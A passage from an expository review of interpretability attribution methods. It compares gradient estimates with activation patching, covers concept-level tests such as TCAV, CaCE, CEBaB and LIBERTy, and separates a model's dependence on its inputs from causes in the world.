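For a single prompt, the method makes 256 exact measurements in each layer. It uses 64 of them for a pilot sample, spread evenly from the neurons with the smallest estimates to those with the largest. It then uses the median error in the pilot to correct the estimate for every neuron it doesn't measure. If most estimates are 0.1 too low, for example, it adds 0.1 to all the unmeasured ones. The other 192 measurements are of the remaining neurons with the largest estimates.

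Compared with patching the largest estimates for the same amount of time, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, and by 11% to 24% in two larger Qwen3 models. In the table above, it reached an error of 1.23% in 1.30 seconds. The pilot has to be representative; when Zhang and colleagues took the correction from the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the two-name task in Gemma-2-9B.

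These gains make little difference to a shortlist. The plain estimates were already within 2% by this measure, and both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Some of the shared error may also come from rounding. Every effect is measured by subtracting the same score for the unpatched run, so a rounding error in that score shifts all the effects equally. When the team recomputed the reference scores more precisely, the gain fell from 17% to 10% on Gemma's two-name task and from 11% to 4% on subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-14B.

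The second setting has many prompts for one task, and a component's error tends to recur across them. Guided-AP therefore measures some effects on 50 calibration prompts, averages the errors for each attention head, and adds that average to the head's mean estimate on new prompts. For statements of fact, this cut the error in the estimated mean effects by 75% in one model and 79% in another, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the calibration measurements directly as the mean effects gave 6 to 15 times more error than correcting the estimates.

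On the two-name task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction increased the error by 52%. The calibration is weighted towards heads with large estimates on a given prompt, and their errors on those prompts may not be typical. For subject–verb agreement, Zhang and colleagues could not establish a gain. Calibration also takes time, and they project that, where the correction helps, it saves time overall only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, the time is better spent on extra patching. Zhang and Wang's main experiments used between 35 and 280 prompts per task, and many studies would therefore be too short to benefit.

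### Scoring sets instead of single components

All of these remedies aim at the effect of patching one component. *Matryoshka attribution* describes a method with a different aim, which is to order components so that the first k of them preserve the behaviour as well as possible, for every k. It learns the order by gradient descent:

1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Pick an original and a contrast input, and a random number k.
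3. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores getting higher weights.
4. Run the network with each component set to a mixture. A weight of 1 leaves it to compute as usual, and a weight of 0 gives it its value on the contrast input.
5. Use a backward pass to find how each score affects M, and adjust the scores to raise M.
6. Repeat from step 2, typically 500 times for whole components and 5,000 times for connections.

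The first step is a variant of integrated gradients. All the scores start equal, so with N components every weight is k/N, and each component's value is a fraction t = k/N of the way from its contrast value to its original one. Each score is then adjusted in proportion to t(1 − t) times the difference between that component's product of gradient and change and the average product over all components. Averaged over the random choice of k, this is integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, minus the same average. In later steps the scores are no longer equal, so the method measures each component's gradient while the components it currently ranks highest are mostly intact and the rest are mostly replaced.

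The paper's main test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. It covers twelve combinations of task and language model. For each attribution method, the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components or connections, replaces the rest with their values on the contrast input, and measures how much of the gap between two answers' logits remains. A result of 0 means the model does no better than if everything were replaced, and 1 means it matches the full model. The benchmark repeats this for ten fractions kept, from 0.1% to 100%, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

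Sets that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected sets often produce a gap several times larger than the model's own. This can happen when a set leaves out components that reduce support for the answer. If some components add 5 to the gap and others subtract 3, the full model's gap is 2, but keeping only the first group gives 5. The method also trains on the same quantity the benchmark measures. Its lead therefore shows that it is very good at finding sets that promote an answer, but not that those sets reproduce how the model arrives at it.

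*Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges that the gap is unbounded and that large sets dominate the score. It adds a second measure, how often the right answer still ranks first, which gives more weight to small sets. On that measure, the method scored above integrated gradients or slightly below it, depending on the component type.

Zhang and Wang's results on the benchmark also depend on the measure used. On one measure, EAP-IG scored 3.29 on the two-name task in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 2.15 for five-step correction and 1.28 for plain gradient estimates. On the other measure, which penalises any departure from the full model, the plain estimates did best.

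### Are single effects the right target?

Even perfectly measured single effects can fail to identify the best set. Let

M = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4x₃,

with all three features at 1 and replacement values of 0, so that M is 1.4. Removing x₁ or x₂ alone does nothing, while removing x₃ lowers M by 0.4, so single removals rank x₃ first. Restoring one feature when all three are at 0 raises M by 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 0.4 for x₃, so single restorations put x₁ and x₂ ahead. But keeping x₁ and x₂ gives only 1, whereas keeping x₃ with either of them gives the full 1.4. The best order is x₁, x₃, x₂, or the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped.

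That order is also misleading, because it puts x₂ last even though x₂ can do everything that x₁ can. A component's low rank means only that the components ranked above it make it unnecessary.

Single effects are therefore the right measure for claiming that changing a particular head would change the answer. A learned order is better evidence that a particular set of components is enough to produce the answer. The two often agree. *Matryoshka attribution* treats one-at-a-time patching as a strong baseline and finds that it ranks components much as the paper's learned order does. The weaker gradient methods disagree with the learned order mainly about MLP layers, where gradient estimates also compared poorly with patching.

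No single ranking of features can always give the best set of every size. If M = x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃, with all three features at 1, the best single feature to keep is x₃, which gives 0.5, but the best pair is x₁ and x₂, which gives 1. Such conflicts may be uncommon in real models, since two older methods that learned a separate set for each size still found sets that were nearly nested.

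## Do scores for pixels, tokens and components support claims about concepts?

People usually want to say that a classifier relies on fur colour, or that a hiring model responds to an applicant's sex. A derivative is taken with respect to something much smaller, such as one pixel or one number in a token's vector. To use derivatives to support a claim about a concept, a researcher has to say which change in those numbers counts as changing the concept. The gradient estimates the effect of that change only if the change is small enough. Otherwise, the researcher has to make the change and measure the result.

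### Swapping words

A token's gradient describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the token's vector, but a tiny change to the vector for "good" doesn't produce another word's vector. A claim about swapping words concerns a finite change, δ, equal to the new word's vector minus the old one's.

Suppose each vector holds two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and M = v₁ + v₁v₂. The vector for "good" is (1, 0), so M is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1).

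| New word | Its vector | Gradient times change | Effect Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | (−1, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| fine | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

A saliency map might colour "good" by the length of its gradient, 1.41. This length is the slope in the steepest direction, and there may be no word in that direction.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses gradient times change to estimate how much each token of an answer adds to the answer's score from a reward model. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a search method that estimates the effect of putting any word in the vocabulary at any position in a prompt. The method relies on these estimates to predict the effects of real swaps, but it also runs the model on a shortlist of candidates and keeps the best one.

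Integrated gradients has an extra difficulty with words, because points on a straight line between two word vectors may lie far from any real word (*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, 2024). *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) therefore chooses path points close to real words. Running the model once with each word gives the exact effect of a single swap, without any need for integrated gradients. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) similarly swaps in words with nearby vectors and compares samples of the model's responses, without using gradients.

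The unit can also be a whole sentence. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete one step at a time from a model's written reasoning and measure how probable the later steps remain. They keep the later text unchanged, so they measure a step's direct influence on each later step. The test doesn't show whether the model would have reached a different answer if it had written the rest afresh without the deleted step.

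### Changing many pixels together

Making a dog's fur darker changes thousands of pixels at once. For a very small change, the effect follows from the chain rule:

rate of change of M with the concept = sum over pixels of (derivative for the pixel × rate at which the pixel changes with the concept).

Suppose the fur covers 10,000 pixels, each with a derivative of −0.001. None stands out on a saliency map, but darkening them all by 0.1 raises M by 1. Now suppose two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of 50 and −50. Both are bright on the map, but darkening them equally has no effect because the network responds only to their difference.

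The network's weights supply only the first factor in the sum. The second, how pixels change as fur darkens, is a fact about photographs and has to come from elsewhere. The easiest substitute is to delete a region of the image. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) blanks out the box around an anatomical structure and measures how the probability of the model's original answer changes. It reports that blanking the box gave a stronger signal than blanking only the structure's own pixels. But the box also contains other pixels, so some of the stronger signal may not come from the structure.

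### Concepts as directions inside the network

Another approach is to look for the concept in the network's internal values. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a linear classifier to separate the internal values for images with the concept from those for images without it. The classifier gives a direction for the concept, and TCAV takes the derivative of a class score along that direction.

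In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) compared TCAV with the causal effect of actually changing a concept. They define this effect as the classifier's average output when an intervention makes the concept present, minus its average output when an intervention makes it absent. To measure it exactly, they built datasets in which they controlled how each image was made. In one, the classes were horizontal and vertical bars, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. In another, the classes were bathrooms and showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the picture.

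The table shows the results when the concept appeared in different shares of the two classes. The fourth column is the difference in average output between images that happened to have the concept and images that didn't.

| Dataset | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Difference without intervening | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
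| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The first row is the most serious problem for TCAV, since the network ignored colour completely. The other gaps are harder to interpret because TCAV, in its original form, reports the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive. A score of 1.00 can therefore come from derivatives that are all tiny, and the score isn't on the same scale as a change in output.

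Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class distorted TCAV's results. If so, the error probably lies in the direction used to represent colour, not in the derivative. Suppose a network holds two numbers, o for orientation (1 for horizontal, −1 for vertical) and r for colour (1 for red, −1 for green), and M = 3o. If 90% of red bars are horizontal and 90% of green bars are vertical, the average values of (o, r) are (0.8, 1) for red bars and (−0.8, −1) for green bars. Using the difference, (1.6, 2), as the direction for "red" gives a predicted effect of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8. Repainting a green bar red changes the values by (0, 2) and has no effect on M. The gradient, (3, 0), gives the correct effect for both changes, but only repainting changes colour alone.

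Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pairs that differ only in the concept, for use with photographs that nobody can edit exactly. On the bars, the average over generated pairs was close to the true value (0.59 against 0.58 in the second row). When the generator altered existing images, the estimate was only 0.30. An imperfect editor can therefore introduce errors even though the classifier runs as usual.

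### Edited restaurant reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to text in *CEBaB*. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that each rewrite changed only one aspect: the food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, a rewrite might turn praise for the food into criticism, or remove any mention of it. With the rewrites, the dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each one, and the majority label matched the intended edit 99% of the time.

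The effect of a concept on a model is then the difference between its outputs for two versions of one review. Abraham and colleagues tested how well existing methods could predict this difference for a BERT language model they had trained to predict star ratings. A simple baseline did best. It found a different review that seemed to have the desired combination of aspects, and subtracted the model's output for the original review from its output for that one. Only two other methods, neither of them TCAV, matched the baseline on any of the three measures.

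This isn't a fair test of gradients, because TCAV wasn't told which change to predict. It gave the same scores whether the edit changed the food from bad to good or from good to unmentioned. Scores built for the wrong replacement also did badly in the fly-vision network. A fairer test would multiply the gradient by the change in internal values that each kind of edit typically causes.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is a successor with longer texts and more concepts. It covers job applications, medical forum posts and interviews with nurses about violence at work. The researchers wrote equations for how the concepts affect one another, then had GPT-4o write a text from the resulting values. To change a concept, they set its value, recalculated everything it influences, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same fictional author and outline.

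Changing the applicant's sex therefore means something different from editing a pronoun. In the job-application equations, sex affects education and work experience, so the new text may describe a different career. Methods that use a language model to edit the text had done well on CEBaB, where people wrote the edits, but did poorly here. They put two concept changes in the right order only 49% of the time, compared with 74% for the best method, which searches for similar texts with the desired value. None of the eight methods was a plain gradient, but one used TCAV's concept directions. In the two examples Toker and colleagues list for that method, it found one of the three most important concepts.

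### Changing a property by degrees

Both benchmarks compare two versions of an input. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) instead change one property of an image gradually. They give an image-editing model an instruction, such as to darken the fur, and increase the instruction's strength in steps. They run the classifier on every version, estimate the slope of its output at each step from the differences between outputs, and average the absolute values of the slopes. These slopes are gradients with respect to fur colour, not pixels, and estimating them requires no backward pass.

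Comparing only the end points can miss an effect that shows up in the intermediate steps. As someone's hair goes from brown to grey to white, an age classifier might first predict a higher age and then a lower one, since some young people bleach their hair. If the output goes from 0.2 to 0.7 and back to 0.2, the total effect is 0, but the output changes by 0.5 at each step. However, the score has no sign, and random fluctuations also raise it. To account for these fluctuations, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the steps many times and check whether the real order gives an unusually high score.

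One test of the method used three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. For a light-furred dog, darkening the fur made both biased networks change their answer, while the ordinary one still answered "dog". Yet the scores for fur colour were close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. The gap was clearer when averaged over all the test images of dark cats, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 against 0.0015. All three networks respond to fur colour, so anyone claiming that a network "relies on" it should state whether changing the colour is enough to change the answer.

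Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict which edits would change a network's answer. For the two biased networks, the score was right 84% and 82% of the time, compared with about 64% for integrated gradients. The score had a large advantage because it is computed from the network's outputs on the edited images, which also determine whether the answer changed. The predictions from saliency methods used only how much the maps differed before and after the edit. The comparison mainly shows that maps are a poor substitute for running the network on the edited image.

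The method tests only properties that someone has thought of, and the editor may also change other things. People can at least look at the edited pictures and discard the bad ones.

### Learned features and the wrong target

Learned features seem to avoid the problem of finding a concept's direction, since each is meant to correspond to one concept. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attribution scores for such features in GPT-2 small. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a film review was positive. They then scored 116 features with gradient times change, integrated gradients and SHAP.

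A feature's measured effect is the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful" when that feature is increased inside GPT-2. For the linear probe, all three methods give the same scores. The sizes of these scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the sizes of the effects, and the correlation was −0.05 when signs were included. Results for the non-linear probe were similar, but the methods agreed much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

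Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution scores need causal checks. That seems right, but the low correlations between scores and measured effects don't show that the gradients were wrong. The scores explain the probe's output, while the effects are measured in GPT-2, which doesn't use the probe. For a linear probe, the gradient times the change in input gives the exact change in output, so none of the disagreement can come from curvature or interactions in the probe.

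The change was also wrong. For feature j, the linear probe's score is

wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ over 100 background reviews),

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged this over 2,000 other reviews. Both groups are random samples from one dataset, so the averaged difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is arbitrary. The intervention always increased the feature, so the matching estimate is wⱼ times a positive number. The probe's weights are its gradient, and they had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects. In other words, the derivative predicted the direction moderately well, even for the wrong network, until an unsuitable change scrambled its sign.

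In another test, they added or deleted a word expressing sentiment and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activations had changed. The AUROC was 0.79 for additions and 0.52, about chance, for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a feature that responded to the deleted word is inactive in the edited sentence, so its score there is likely to be small.

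### One direction, different effects

Even a well-chosen direction can promote a concept in one sentence and suppress it in another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why with the derivative of the probability that a language model gives to words expressing the concept. If those words have total probability p and a small move raises their logits equally, the first-order effect is

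p × (rise in their logits − average rise over all words, weighted by probability).

Suppose the concept's probability p is 0.1 and the move raises the concept's logits by 1 per unit. If nothing else changes, p rises at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. But if the move also raises the logit of an unrelated word with probability 0.5 by 2 per unit, the probability-weighted average rise is 1.1 and the rate is 0.1 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.01, so the concept becomes less likely even though its logits rise.

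Shafran and Geva split this effect into three factors. Capacity is how much the move changes the logits. Responsiveness is highest when the concept's words already have a moderate probability, and alignment is whether the move raises the right logits. They tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sorting cases by these factors and then adding the concept's direction to the model's internal values. Low capacity reduced the measured effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The derivatives were therefore informative about real interventions when computed in the same context.

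They also calculated the best direction for each concept separately in different contexts. In most of the models, the directions for one concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction from one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. So a successful intervention on one sentence is poor evidence that "the model's concept of trust" has the same effect everywhere.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

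All these tests measure what the model's output depends on, not what causes the outcome that the model predicts. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make this distinction explicitly and limit their method to an input's influence on the function the network has learned.

Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will stay an extra week. One input, x₁, is 1 for patients with an infection, and the other, x₂, is 1 for patients with a fever. In the hospital's records the two always go together, and these patients always stay longer. The trained model happens to be M = x₂. Its derivative with respect to x₂ is 1, and changing x₂ from 1 to 0 lowers M by exactly 1. The same records could come from either of two worlds:

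| | World A: the infection causes the fever, and the fever prolongs the stay | World B: the infection causes the fever and, separately, prolongs the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on M of changing x₂ from 1 to 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Effect of curing only the fever on the stay | One week shorter | None |

The effect on the model is exact and identical in both worlds, so we can't tell from it which one the hospital is in. We also can't infer that the fever input affects the model from the fact that fever prolongs the stay, because training could equally have produced M = x₁, which doesn't depend on that input.

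More varied records would help separate these two inputs, but a good model can still depend on things that don't cause the outcome. In Toker and colleagues' medical posts, the disease causes the symptoms. Changing whether a post mentions a headache shifted one model's probabilities by a total of 0.40 across the possible diseases, although the simulated patient's disease stayed the same. That isn't a fault in the model, because a diagnosis has to depend on symptoms.

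In other cases, comparing the two effects can reveal a fault. When the service described in Abraham and colleagues' reviews changed from bad to good, readers' ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, but the model's prediction rose by 1.42. Service therefore affected the model's predictions more than it affected the readers' ratings. The readers' figure describes how people rate a text, not how much an improvement in service would please diners. To find that out, or to tell World A from World B, someone would have to improve the service or treat the fever and observe the result.
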